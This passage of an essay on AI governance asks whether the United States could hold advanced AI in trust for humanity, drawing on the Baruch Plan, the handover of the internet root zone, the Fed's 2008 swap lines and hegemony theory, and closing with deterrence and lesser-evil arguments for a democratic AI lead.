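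The Marshallese case suggests that formal legal terms alone would not have made the United States a reliable trustee of the bomb. A legal trust with clear terms did not protect the Marshallese, because the trustee could block the only body able to enforce it. Legal scholars have since argued that every state already owes duties to foreigners as a trustee for humanity, but their proposals have the same enforcement problem.

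### Kant's objection and the provisional holder

Immanuel Kant gave a reason why even a loyal trustee could not create duties for others by appointing itself. His example in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) was property. Suppose a settler fences unclaimed land and declares it his. If the land really is his, everyone else now has a duty to keep off, even though they are as free as he is and never agreed to this. Kant concluded that one person's "unilateral will" can't make a binding law for everyone. Only a common will can, which in practice means a shared legal order that binds the settler too.

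Voting doesn't answer the objection, because the will that 150 million Americans share is still as unilateral towards the Soviet Union or India as the settler's.

Kant thought that until there was a government, the settler could hold his field *provisionally* and defend it against people who would simply take it, as long as he held it in a way that could fit into a common legal order and was ready to enter one. Truman's defenders can say that he held the bomb on these terms, since no world authority existed and he offered to put it under one as soon as the others would agree. People who now want a coalition of democracies to control advanced AI until broader institutions exist are making a similar argument.

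This answer explains why Truman needed nobody's permission to lock up the designs in 1945, but not why anyone else should have stayed without a bomb. A settler who fences one field leaves his neighbours free to fence others on the same terms, and they have to respect his claim only if he respects theirs. If he announces that all the land there will ever be is under his care, he is asking them for something he doesn't offer in return. Truman, to his credit, never claimed that the Soviet Union had a duty to obey him by not building a bomb. Baruch proposed to create such a duty by treaty, for Americans as well, as Kant would have wanted.

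A provisional holder must also make a real effort to end its control. The American record on this is mixed. Baruch's offer was "subject of course to our constitutional processes", so two thirds of the Senate would have had to approve the treaty, and under the 1946 Act Congress alone decided when safeguards were good enough for sharing to resume. Every country has its own process for approving treaties, and the Soviet government was at least as free to refuse. But the Americans had the bomb until there was an agreement, so delay hurt them less than anyone else. A holder in that position should be expected to compromise more than the others, but Baruch hardly changed his position after June 1946.

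Some Americans wanted to go further and threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. Kant's *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) does not support such a threat. Kant thought that individuals without a government could force each other into a common legal order, but that states could not, because each already has a legal order of its own.

### Where AI differs from the bomb

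Truman's government had paid for the bomb and owned the factories, the designs and the finished weapons. With the Senate's agreement, Truman could have handed them all over. Private companies own the frontier models of 2026, so an American president who promised to place them in trust for humanity would be promising other people's property. The president would have to buy the models, take them under some new law, or settle for regulating the companies, whose shareholders also expect them to serve shareholders' interests.

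Withholding AI also harms outsiders more than withholding the bomb did. Truman's secrecy took away nothing that people abroad already had, and atomic power stations were still years away. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, users lost a product they were paying for. A trustee could do most of its duty with the bomb by keeping it locked up and unused. Doing the same with AI would fail the people the trustee was supposed to serve, so it would have to decide repeatedly who gets access and for what.

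Baruch proposed that the Authority run dangerous work itself and license harmless work, such as making radioactive tracers for medicine. He admitted that the line between them wasn't "hard and fast", but the Authority could at least have measured the uranium involved. With AI, the same model may do both kinds of work. Fable 5 could find flaws in a codebase for the people defending it or for someone planning to break in, and the two requests might look identical.

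The Authority was also supposed to lead the world in atomic knowledge, because Baruch thought it could not otherwise recognize misuse. In 1946 that meant taking over the work of a single government programme, which the United States was willing to give up on certain conditions. An equivalent body for AI would have to overtake OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and their Chinese competitors, or persuade all of them to hand over what they know.

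## US government stewardship of the internet's address system, 1998 to 2016

The Soviet Union ended the American atomic monopoly before the United States gave it up, but the US government did give up its authority over the internet's address system. From 1998, every change to the directory at the top of that system needed the Commerce Department's approval. The department called itself the system's "historic steward", and it let that role lapse in 2016.

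### The root zone and the veto

Computers on the internet find each other by number, and the domain name system lets people use names instead. The last part of a name, such as .com or .fr, is a top-level domain. The *root zone file* lists every top-level domain (there were more than 1,400 in 2016), along with its operator and the servers that hold its directory. If someone deleted .fr from the file, websites with .fr names would keep running, but most of the world's computers would soon be unable to find them by name.

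The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, described how the file changed. According to GAO's *Department of Commerce* (2016), each change went through four steps:

1. The operator of a top-level domain asked for the change. The request went to ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, a non-profit company in California.
2. ICANN checked the request against policies that people from many countries had worked out together, and sent it to the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA.
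3. NTIA checked that ICANN had followed its own procedures and authorized the change. It was not supposed to judge the content.
4. Verisign, an American company, edited the file and passed it on to the operators of the internet's 13 root servers.

The department therefore had a veto. ICANN also did this work under a government contract, so the department could give the job to someone else. IP-Watch (2008) pointed out that this would remain true however independent ICANN became in other ways.

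The veto was weaker than it looks, because no law requires anyone to use this file. It is public, and network operators use it because everyone else does. If Washington had deleted .fr, operators could have gone back to an older copy. But they would have had to do so together, since a network that switched alone risked being cut off from the rest.

### A temporary role that lasted eighteen years

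The US government had paid for much of the research behind the internet, and it meant to hand over the address system quickly. In July 1997 President Clinton told the Commerce Department to help privatize the system's governance. The department signed an agreement with the new ICANN in November 1998, and people involved told GAO they had expected to finish by 2000.

The veto dates from an October 1998 contract amendment that required Network Solutions, the company that then maintained the file, to get written direction from NTIA before changing it. A former official told GAO that NTIA added the requirement partly because it feared the company would try to take control of the file. Congress never voted to create the veto.

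The department then gave ICANN contracts in 2000, 2001, 2003, 2006 and 2012. On 30 June 2005 it announced that the United States would "maintain its historic role" in approving changes. The government promised in NTIA's *U.S. Principles on the Internet's Domain Name and Addressing System* (2005) to do nothing that would harm the system's operation, and it accepted that other governments had legitimate concerns about their own country domains, but it no longer promised to give up this role. InternetNews' *U.S. To Keep Control of Internet DNS* noted that the government was keeping its veto despite its earlier pledges.

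Other governments were about to discuss the matter at the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference in Tunis that November. In July a UN working group had concluded that no single government should have a pre-eminent role in running the internet. Brazil, China and Iran opposed the American position. In September the European Union, which had been closer to the United States, also proposed that governments share oversight. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice wrote to the British foreign secretary, whose country held the EU presidency, asking the EU to reconsider.

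These governments objected that the US government approved the entries for every other country's national domain, a job none of them had given it. None of their domains had been deleted. On the day the summit opened, the US House of Representatives voted 423 to 0 for the Commerce Department to keep its oversight. In the summit's closing text, governments agreed that they should all have an equal role and that no country should be involved in decisions about another's domain. They also set up a forum for further discussion, but it had no power over the root zone, and the department kept its veto.

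### The .xxx dispute

In the same year, ICANN tentatively approved .xxx, a domain for pornography that a Florida company, ICM Registry, wanted to run. American conservative groups objected. The Los Angeles Times (2005) quoted a lawyer for one of them, the Family Research Council, who said the domain would not protect children and would only give pornographers another address besides .com.

The Commerce Department received nearly 6,000 letters and emails expressing concern. In August its assistant secretary, Michael Gallagher, asked ICANN to delay its final approval, though an AP report in The Washington Times (2005) says he did not urge it to reject the domain. ICANN postponed the decision, then turned ICM down in May 2006.

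It is unclear whether this counts as using the veto. ICANN never asked the department to enter .xxx in the file, so the department never refused. The chairman of ICANN's committee of governments, Mohd Sharil Tarmizi, had also asked for a delay, reporting "a strong sense of discomfort" among many countries, according to CBS News. ICANN might have backed down without hearing from Washington, but the department's veto gave its letter more weight. ICM later obtained 88 pages of internal documents, and a CircleID commentary, *XXX Litigation Looms*, concluded that domestic political pressure had influenced how the United States supervised ICANN.

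The department withheld other papers, including a draft on its "procedural options" for .xxx. The Internet Governance Project, a group of academics who criticized the American role, thought officials might have considered overruling ICANN. The group also said the withheld papers would have shown how the United States lobbied other governments to oppose the domain. If so, the United States itself caused some of the discomfort that Tarmizi reported.

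The dispute ended in a way that helped the Commerce Department's reputation. ICANN approved .xxx in March 2011, after an independent panel had criticized its earlier refusal. Neelie Kroes, a senior European Commission official, asked the department to delay the domain, although the EU had tried six years earlier to dilute the power this would require. The Obama administration also disliked .xxx, but it declined to reverse ICANN's decision on its own.

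Digital Watch's *IANA transition and ICANN accountability* finds no record that the department refused a change ICANN had decided on. The government probably had more influence through the threat of replacing ICANN. Four American states later claimed in court that it had threatened not to renew ICANN's contract in 2011 and 2012, when it invited other bids before choosing ICANN again. The new contract gave ICANN 18 more tasks, including performance standards and a complaints process. NTIA had added many of them because internet users and companies around the world wanted ICANN to be more accountable, so people outside the United States gained something from American pressure.

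This was much more restraint than the Commerce Department showed with Fable 5 in June 2026. Yet Best Bits, a coalition of civil society groups, observed in 2014 that the role had worried governments and others for over a decade even though it was not particularly "hands-on". Pettit's account of domination explains why restraint didn't end the objection. The department had shown in 2005 that it could change its mind about giving up the role. The .xxx campaign showed whose opinions the department was likely to hear, because 6,000 letters to the Malaysian government would have reached officials who had no veto.

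### Letting the contract run out

As late as 2008, the department had no plans even to discuss changing its role, according to CircleID. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance made that position harder to defend. That October, the heads of ICANN and other technical bodies called for faster progress towards international oversight.

On 14 March 2014, NTIA asked ICANN to organize the drafting of a plan to replace the US government's role. The plan had to have broad support, keep the address system stable and open, meet the needs of the system's customers, and preserve "multistakeholder" governance, in which companies, engineers, campaigners and governments all take part. NTIA would not accept a replacement led by governments or by an intergovernmental organization.

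So the US government chose what kind of body could succeed it, and it ruled out the UN control that some of its critics wanted. This was itself a unilateral decision about everyone's internet. In its favour, the condition excluded the US government along with all the others. Hamadoun Touré still welcomed the announcement (CircleID, 2014), although the UN telecommunications agency he ran was an obvious candidate for the job.

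Anyone could join the work on the plan, which took two years and involved more than 600 meetings and calls, and 33,000 messages. Under the new rules, representatives of internet users, businesses, technical bodies and governments could together remove ICANN's board, a power that humanity as a whole never had over Truman. The contract expired at midnight on 30 September 2016.

ICANN remained a California corporation, and American courts can still give it orders. In August 2016, for example, appeals court judges in Washington decided whether people with court judgments against Iran could seize Iran's country domain. The ruling was good for Iranians: the judges refused to allow the seizure because it would harm ICANN and others around the world.

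### The case for keeping the power

Many Republicans in Congress wanted the United States to keep its role. Congress had barred NTIA from spending money to give up that role before 30 September 2016. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas and three colleagues argued that NTIA had broken this law just by preparing for the handover, according to The Daily Signal's *Government Blesses ICANN Transition*.

They argued that under Article IV of the Constitution, only Congress can authorize the disposal of property that belongs to the United States, so the president could not give away the root zone file on his own if it was government property. In 2015, Cruz and three other members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office whether it was.

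GAO concluded in September 2016 that the file was probably not government property. Ownership usually includes a right to exclude others, but anyone can copy the file, and it can't be copyrighted because it is a plain list of facts, like a telephone directory. The government did own the right to have ICANN continue the work until the contract expired. Letting the contract expire would not give that right away, and GAO thought NTIA also had the authority to end the contract early. GAO acknowledged that no court had decided the question and that it couldn't find some of the original contracts. It added that Congress could pass a law to continue American control.

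Congress passed no such law and left the spending ban out of the next budget act. On 28 September the attorneys general of Arizona, Texas, Oklahoma and Nevada sued. They said in the State of Arizona's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2016) that the government was ceding its "trusteeship" without authority and that ICANN might one day delete .gov, which the states used for their websites. Their lawyer compared the change to a bulldozer about to demolish a historic building, according to The Register (2016).

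The government replied that no statute had ever required it to oversee the system. NTIA's *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2016) called the contract "no-cost and largely symbolic", but also warned that extending it would damage American credibility and embolden authoritarian governments that wanted UN control. If both claims were true, the contract was politically important even though it was mostly symbolic.

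Judge George Hanks refused to stop the handover. He found that the states were unlikely to win and that their fears were "speculation", according to Domain Incite's *Judge says IANA transition suit unlikely to succeed*. Hanks (2016) wrote that if ICANN had harmed the states in the past, it had done so under the oversight they wanted to preserve. The states dropped the case on 14 October, as Domain Mondo's *IANA Transition* (2016) reports, so no court gave a final ruling on whether the executive could give up the power on its own.

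The states lost, but Cruz's democratic argument deserves to be taken seriously. If a president holds a power for the American people, their representatives should have a say before he gives it up. The department, however, claimed to be a steward for users everywhere. Suppose a guardian holds money for an orphan and says he can't return it until his own children have voted. The better he represents his children, the worse off the orphan is. A national mandate can likewise give citizens a reason to treat a power held for others as their own. The four states spoke of trusteeship, but most of the losses they feared would have fallen on themselves and their citizens.

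Cruz's side also argued that foreign governments would gain influence over the internet. A steward had more reason to consider this argument, because it concerned the interests of users everywhere. But many of those users had organizations that could speak for them, and the Internet Society's *IANA Amicus Brief* (2016) shows technical and business groups supporting the release in court.

### What made release possible

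The US government lost little by giving up its root zone role. ICANN charged it nothing, and it earned nothing from its veto. Control over AI is worth far more to the United States, which has traded access to chips for investment and can pressure a company or an ally by threatening to cut off a model.

The root zone also had little military value. The file was already public, so handing over control of it gave nobody a weapon. Frontier models, by contrast, can find ways into other countries' networks, and American forces reportedly used Claude to help identify targets in Iran. No defence department would give up control of such systems as readily.

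The handover was easier mainly because other people were already doing the work. Engineers set the technical standards, regional bodies handed out addresses, and ICANN had been processing changes to the address system for over fifteen years. After 1 October 2016 they continued without needing the US government's approval. The same is partly true of AI, because researchers in several countries test frontier models and share methods. But no public testing body runs a frontier model, and none could take over from the companies that do.

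The law would also make it harder to hand control of AI to an international body. NTIA could let its contract lapse because no statute required it to keep the role, but the export control statute makes American leadership in technology a matter of national security. A politician who opposed a transfer of AI control, as Ted Cruz opposed NTIA's transfer, could cite that statute against an official who wanted to make one.

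Some smaller jobs in AI do resemble managing the root zone, such as keeping a common register of security incidents or maintaining agreed tests for models. A government could hand these over and give up little power, because it would still decide who gets the models.

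## Dollar lending in the 2008 crisis: whether supplying world order earns the right to lead it

Running the root zone cost the US government almost nothing, so it could hardly claim that doing so had earned it a right to lead. The claim has more appeal when a service is urgent and only one country can supply it. In the autumn of 2008, banks in much of the world ran short of dollars, and the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, lent foreign central banks more than $500 billion. Defenders of American leadership can argue that a leading state does this for everyone, and that other countries should defer to it in return.

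### How the Fed lent dollars abroad

Before the crisis, banks outside the United States had built up about $10 trillion in dollar assets, including securities backed by risky American mortgages. Broz (2014), in *The Politics of Rescuing the World's Financial System*, explains that the banks paid for these assets with short-term dollar loans that they kept renewing. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, lenders stopped renewing the loans. A French bank could ask the European Central Bank (ECB) for help, but the ECB creates euros, and the bank owed dollars.

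The Fed got dollars to such banks through *swap lines*, agreements under which two central banks exchange currencies and later reverse the exchange. In its first swap with the ECB, the Fed handed over $10 billion for €6.93 billion, and the ECB lent the dollars to eurozone banks. After 28 days the ECB returned the $10 billion, took back its euros at the original exchange rate, and paid about $36 million in interest, at 4.65 percent a year. If a French bank had failed to repay, the ECB would have taken the loss, as the Federal Reserve's *Central Bank Liquidity Swap Lines* sets out. The Fed could lose money only if a foreign central bank defaulted.

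Between December 2007 and October 2008 the Fed opened swap lines with fourteen central banks: the ECB and those of Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden and Switzerland. The amount outstanding peaked at $586 billion in December 2008, according to Broz. Every borrower repaid, and the lines expired on 1 February 2010.

Congress had told the Fed to pursue high employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates at home, not to look after the world. The Fed justified the swap lines on the grounds that dollar shortages abroad could damage the American economy. According to Brookings (2018), Fed officials also felt some commitment to global stability because the United States issues the world's main reserve currency.

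The Fed cites Section 14 of the Federal Reserve Act as its authority for the swap lines. *The Federal Reserve's Questionable Legal Basis for Foreign Central Bank Liquidity Swaps* (Perry 2020) argues that the Fed had no statutory authority to set them up. Some members of Congress thought the lines looked like unauthorized foreign aid. In 2012 the House voted 327 to 98 for a bill to open the Fed's dealings with foreign central banks to congressional scrutiny, but the Senate's Democratic leaders blocked it.

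### Who got a line and who didn't

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, also decided which countries received a dollar swap line. The US president appoints some of its members and the regional reserve banks choose the others, so voters had elected none of them. On 28 October 2008, a week before the US presidential election, the committee discussed lines of $30 billion each for Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore. The Federal Reserve's transcript, *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on October 28-29, 2008*, records officials speaking with unusual frankness about how they chose.

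Nathan Sheets, the economist who presented the proposal, gave three tests for lending to a country. It had to be large and important to the financial system, its policies had to be sound, and a line had to be likely to make a difference. Iceland had asked for one to two billion dollars, but its banks owed about $170 billion, and the staff thought so small a loan would do little to restore confidence in them. The Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, had consulted the secretaries of the Treasury and of state, who agreed that these were the right four countries and that the Fed probably shouldn't add more. When a member asked whether other countries had approached the Fed, Sheets said they had, and that the staff had done "everything we possibly can to discourage it".

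*Drawing the line* (Sahasrabuddhe, 2019) lists seven countries that the Fed is known to have refused: Chile, the Dominican Republic, Iceland, India, Indonesia, Peru and Turkey. There may have been more. India's case is the hardest to explain, because its economy was worth over a trillion dollars and American banks had more at stake there than in Brazil. Sheets told the committee that India's financial system was less developed and less connected to the rest of the world. The governor of India's central bank later said the Americans also had reservations because the rupee was not fully convertible.

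Scholars disagree about what decided these cases. Broz finds that American banks' exposure to a country was the best predictor of whether it got a line, accounting on its own for 59 percent of the variation. Sahasrabuddhe thinks exposure is a weaker explanation of which emerging economies got one. She thinks the Fed favoured countries that let capital move freely and that had influence in American-led institutions without challenging them. For example, the Fed turned South Korea down in September, then approved it soon after the announcement that Korea would chair the G20 group of large economies in 2010. The timing suggests that Korea's new role mattered, but the panic had also become much worse in those weeks, which could explain the change by itself.

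On either account the Fed was serving American interests, as Timothy Geithner, then head of the New York Fed, said at the meeting. He thought that issuing the world's reserve currency brought some burdens, but added, "Not that we have an obligation in this sense, but we have an interest". A trustee, by contrast, has an obligation to act for its beneficiaries.

The terms were unequal too. The four new borrowers could draw only $5 billion at a time and needed approval for each drawing, while Switzerland had more freedom. GAO found that the Fed let the Swiss National Bank use swap dollars, generally no more than about $13 billion, to help take over bad assets from the bank UBS. When a committee member asked whether Brazil might do something similar, Sheets said he wasn't prepared to give the new borrowers "carte blanche".

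The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Federal Reserve to publish who had used the lines, how much they had drawn and on what terms. Foreigners could read this account, but it existed because the American Congress wanted it, and a country the Fed had refused a line could not appeal.

As chair of the G20, South Korea proposed making these swap lines permanent, so that access to dollars would no longer depend on one country's goodwill. The Fed preferred not to commit itself in advance. In 2013 it made five of its lines permanent, with the ECB and the central banks of Britain, Canada, Japan and Switzerland. In a later article, Sahasrabuddhe calls the policy necessary and successful but says it reinforced global hierarchies. The Koreans had reason to agree with both judgments, since they had received dollars in 2008 but could not count on getting them again.

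### A leader that pays and a leader that charges

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger gave the best-known reason to be glad that the Fed acted. In *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973), he argued that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because Britain could no longer stabilize the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. When Austria's largest bank collapsed in 1931, foreign help came slowly and in small amounts, partly because France first wanted Austria to give up a planned customs union with Germany. Kindleberger concluded that a stable world economy needs one country to act as its stabilizer by keeping a market open for goods nobody else will buy, keeping long-term lending steady and lending freely in a panic.

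Political scientists developed this into *hegemonic stability theory*, which holds that international order is most stable when one dominant state supplies it and bears the cost. Order is often a public good, which people benefit from whether or not they pay for it. Small states therefore leave others to supply it, while a very large state may gain enough to pay for it alone.

Suppose a system for stopping financial panics costs 8 and is worth 10 to the leading state and 1 to each of ten followers. No follower would buy it alone, but the leader would, for a net gain of 2. The followers would then benefit without paying.

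The political scientist Duncan Snidal pointed out in "The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory" (1985) that a dominant state can also make the others pay. If the leader charges each follower 1.5, it collects 15, nearly twice what the system costs:

| Who pays | Leader's gain | Each follower's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, so there is no system | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The leader pays the full 8 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
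| The leader pays 8 and charges each follower 1.5 | 17 | −0.5 | 12 |
| The followers pay 0.8 each | 10 | 0.2 | 12 |

The total gain is 12 whoever pays, so a leader can truthfully say that it supplies order and makes the world richer, even when every follower would be better off without the system. No follower would pay 1.5 voluntarily, because it benefits from the system whether or not it pays. The leader therefore has to threaten each follower with a loss greater than 1.5, and a state strong enough to supply order alone can often do so.

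The arrangement in the last row of the table needs no leader if the followers can trust each other to pay. Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) argues that this kind of cooperation is possible. American dominance had declined by the 1970s, yet the rich countries went on cooperating on trade, money and, less successfully, oil. Keohane attributed this to international institutions, which give governments information about each other, make cheating easier to notice and save them from negotiating everything afresh. He thought American power had helped create many of these institutions, which are easier to maintain than to create. The internet's address system followed a similar course after 2016.

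In 2008 the followers could not have managed alone, because only the Fed could create dollars. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), in which nearly every country has some votes, could lend about $250 billion at most, less than half of what the swap lines reached. This supports Kindleberger's theory. The Fed also looked much more like a leader that pays for order than one that charges for it, although it earned interest and took little risk. If Sahasrabuddhe is right, some borrowers also gave diplomatic support in return, which wouldn't appear in the Fed's accounts. And the panic had started in the American mortgage market, as President Nicolas Sarkozy of France reminded the other G20 leaders that year. Other countries therefore owed the United States some thanks for the lending, but less than they would have owed a country that had no part in causing the crisis.

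Kindleberger was explaining why order sometimes exists, and even a leader that pays for all of it doesn't acquire a right to rule by doing so. A landowner who builds a village's flood wall with his own money has done something admirable, but that doesn't make him mayor. Anyone who thinks that supplying order gives a state authority has to explain why. The authority might come from the benefit itself, from the followers' consent, or from a continuing bargain between them and the leader.

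### Authority from benefit

Joseph Raz, whose account of autonomy Abizadeh used in his argument about borders, also developed the most influential theory of authority based on benefit. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he holds that one person normally has authority over another if the second would act better on the reasons she already has by following the first's instructions than by relying on her own judgement. The instructions must be based on those reasons, and they replace her own weighing of them. A pilot landing in fog should fly at the altitude the air traffic controller gives her, even if she would have chosen another, because the controller can see the other planes.

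Under Raz's theory, an air traffic controller can have authority over pilots who never voted for her, so a government could in principle have authority over foreigners. But this authority covers only matters on which following the instructions helps, so the controller can't tell pilots where to spend their holidays. Raz also thinks that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. In 2008 the Fed might have had authority over how foreign central banks auctioned the dollars it lent them, if it understood dollar markets better than they did. That would not have given the United States authority over India's capital controls, let alone its use of AI.

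The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that Raz's test establishes too little even on these narrow matters. Someone might retire much richer if she did whatever a certain financial expert told her. Ignoring him would be foolish, but it wouldn't wrong him. The pilot does seem to have a duty to obey, probably because disobeying would endanger other people. So Raz's argument works best where people have to coordinate to avoid harming each other, as they sometimes do with AI.

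Defenders of American leadership may simply mean that countries that benefit from order owe something in return. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defended such a principle in 1955, and Robert Nozick later objected that people don't incur debts merely because others give them benefits they didn't ask for. Even if Hart is right, each country owes only a fair share of the cost. If everyone in the example paid in proportion to what they gained, the leader would pay 4 and each follower 0.4. A follower that paid its 0.4 would settle its debt without having to obey anyone.

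### What the borrowers agreed to

Lea Brilmayer had argued that a state must justify its power abroad as it does at home, and her *American Hegemony* (1994) extends that argument to a lone superpower. Liberals usually justify government by consent, so she asks whether the consent of weaker states could justify one state's dominance over them.

The swap lines look promising as a case of consent, because all fourteen central banks agreed to them and several had pressed the Fed for one. Some were desperate, which weakens their consent but doesn't cancel it. Similarly, under salvage law, the captain of a sinking ship can agree to pay a rescuer, but a court can change the price afterwards if the rescuer took unfair advantage. No court could review the Fed's terms, but they were mild, and most courts would probably have left them unchanged.

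The Bank of Korea agreed to borrow dollars from the Fed and return them, but it didn't agree that the Fed should decide which countries get dollars in a panic. Neither did India, which got no swap line. Similarly, people who shop at the only pharmacy in town haven't approved the pharmacist's refusal to serve someone else.

Other governments' hypothetical agreement doesn't authorize the Fed's role in the crisis if they would have agreed only to a better arrangement. Perhaps any sensible government would have accepted the Fed in this role, given how badly things went without a lender in 1931, but it would also have asked for something, such as published criteria or a way to appeal. South Korea asked for a more dependable arrangement as soon as it had the chance.

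### Authority as a continuing bargain

The political scientist David Lake thinks that states can acquire authority over each other without a single act of consent. In *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009), he describes authority as an exchange in which the dominant state provides order, and subordinate states comply with its wishes and regard its leadership as rightful. The dominant state also has to accept limits on itself, since otherwise nobody would trust it with the power. Lake finds that countries more subordinate to the United States spend less on defence, are more open to trade and are more likely to join American-led wars, which seems consistent with such an exchange.

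Lake's account explains why Europeans were so angry about the Fable 5 order of June 2026. They thought they had a bargain with the United States, but Washington treated them like everyone else. The account also avoids a weakness in the argument from consent, because followers can withdraw if the leader stops keeping its side of the bargain.

But Lake uses "authority" for what subordinates *accept* as rightful, and people can accept a power that has no right to rule them. It also matters a great deal who accepts it. Lake's *Indirect Rule* (2024) describes how the United States has often governed through local elites who gained from the connection while many of their compatriots resented it. A bargain with a dictator may be very weak evidence of what his subjects owe.

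The bargain may not reach very far, either. The Dominican Republic, where US troops landed in 1965, is one of Lake's main examples of an American subordinate, yet it was among the countries whose requests for dollars the Fed refused in 2008. The IMF may have been a better source of help for it, as Sheets thought it was for smaller countries generally. Still, a state that has deferred to Washington for decades might have expected more in return.

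### Security testing, cyber defence and access to models

The US government could supply several services in AI, and the arguments from benefit, consent and bargaining support different amounts of authority for each.

Security testing is the closest to a pure public good. If an American government laboratory tested every frontier model for its ability to help someone make a dangerous virus, and developers fixed the problems it found before release, the testing would protect people in Lisbon as much as people in Boston. On Raz's account, the laboratory could have real authority over the narrow question of whether a model is safe to deploy, because Portuguese officials with no comparable laboratory would do better to act on its warnings than to guess.

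But they would need some way to know that the laboratory was reliable and that its warnings were about viruses, not trade. The government's claims about Fable 5 did not meet this requirement. Any authority the laboratory had would also come from its competence. If Britain's AI Security Institute did better tests, the authority would belong to the British, regardless of who had won the last American election.

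Shared cyber defence fits Lake's bargain better. Members could report attacks to each other and follow common rules about keeping unrepaired flaws secret, in return for early warnings and help from models like Mythos 5. Governments would have a duty to follow the rules only while they were members, so a country that stayed out would have no duty to hand over its data.

Members would also need protection against the leader. The US National Security Agency reportedly knew of a serious flaw in Windows for years and used it for spying before telling Microsoft. Hackers then leaked the agency's tool, and in May 2017 the WannaCry attack used it to disrupt dozens of British hospital trusts. Britain was one of America's closest intelligence partners, yet its patients were still affected by a decision made in Washington. A serious bargain would give the other members some say over which flaws the leader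 may keep secret.

Access to frontier models is the closest parallel to the swap lines, because the supplier can grant it to one country and refuse it to another. A US government that used the Fed's criteria would give access to countries that were large, well run and able to use the models well. This might be a sensible way to distribute a scarce good, but a hospital in Peru that was refused access would have as little recourse as Peru's central bank did. Those given access would have consented only to the terms of their own use.

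The Fed also never tried to stop anyone from finding help elsewhere. After 2008, Asian governments doubled the swap arrangements they had with each other, and China's central bank offered swap lines in its own currency. Countries could take the Fed's dollars and still prepare in case it later refused them. A government that supplied AI while preventing other countries from building their own would take away that protection. None of the benefits so far would justify that, since countries can share in testing, cyber defence and access without the supplier having a monopoly.

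### Why a monopoly might invite sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that a bid for such a monopoly would also be dangerous. Superintelligence here means AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. A state that had it alone might be able to disarm its rivals, and a state that lost control of it might endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project whether they expect it to succeed or fail. They could start by spying and covertly sabotaging training runs, then attack power supplies or bomb data centres. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

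In the earlier example, every follower gained from the panic-stopping system. Suppose instead that nine followers gain 1 each from a new system and the tenth, a rival power, expects to lose 20 because the system could be used against it. The leader still comes out 2 ahead and the nine followers gain 9 in total, but the rival's loss turns the overall result into a loss of 9. The rival would be willing to spend up to 20 to wreck a system that cost only 8 to build. The leader would then be making the world more violent, rather than calmer as hegemonic stability theory describes.

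A threat of violence doesn't show who is in the right. A clinic keeps its right to open even if a gang threatens to burn it down, and a rival that wanted to stay free to attack its neighbours would deserve little sympathy. But a state that reasonably fears for its survival has a real complaint, and so do people elsewhere who would suffer if the project went wrong or the sabotage led to war.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND question in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) whether the threat of sabotage would keep the balance as stable as the paper suggests. A nuclear missile launch is hard to miss, but a government may not know how close a rival laboratory is to superintelligence, or whether destroying one data centre would delay the project for long. If they are right, a state might succeed in its bid, or its rivals might attack too early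 for fear of missing their chance, and neither would make the bid safer for people outside the contest.

The leader could instead try to remove its rival's reason for fear by letting foreign inspectors into its data centres and promising to share what it builds. This is the most promising reply, although the leader would have to give up much of the secrecy and freedom of action that make a monopoly attractive. The Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, had the same aim and failed because neither side would make itself vulnerable first.

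Deterrence would protect only the states that can carry out such attacks. China might be able to make the United States give up trying to monopolize advanced AI, but Kenya could not. Even if deterrence worked, Kenyans would live with decisions about AI made in Washington and Beijing.

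## Plans for a democratic lead in AI: the lesser-evil argument

An American official could tell those Kenyans that somebody will control advanced AI, and that if the United States doesn't, China will, so they should hope the United States does. This is the lesser-evil argument. It doesn't depend on gratitude for American services or the consent of anyone abroad. Elections matter in this argument only because a government that has to face voters probably behaves better than one that doesn't.

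### Winning first and offering terms afterwards

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its best-known form in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays about superintelligence. His chapter on geopolitics, *The Free World Must Prevail*, uses the 1991 Gulf War to show the value of a technological lead. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to prepare its defenses. A coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced defeated it in 100 hours of ground fighting and lost 292 people, while tens of thousands of Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's. It might even let the leader destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

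He also fears that a dictator with superintelligence would never fall. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who could refuse orders or stage a coup. Robots that obey one man can't do either, and AI systems could check every citizen for disloyalty.

Aschenbrenner writes that he believes in democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and he trusts systems that can notice and correct their mistakes. His case doesn't depend on American values being the right ones, so someone in Lagos or Jakarta who dislikes those values could accept his reasoning.

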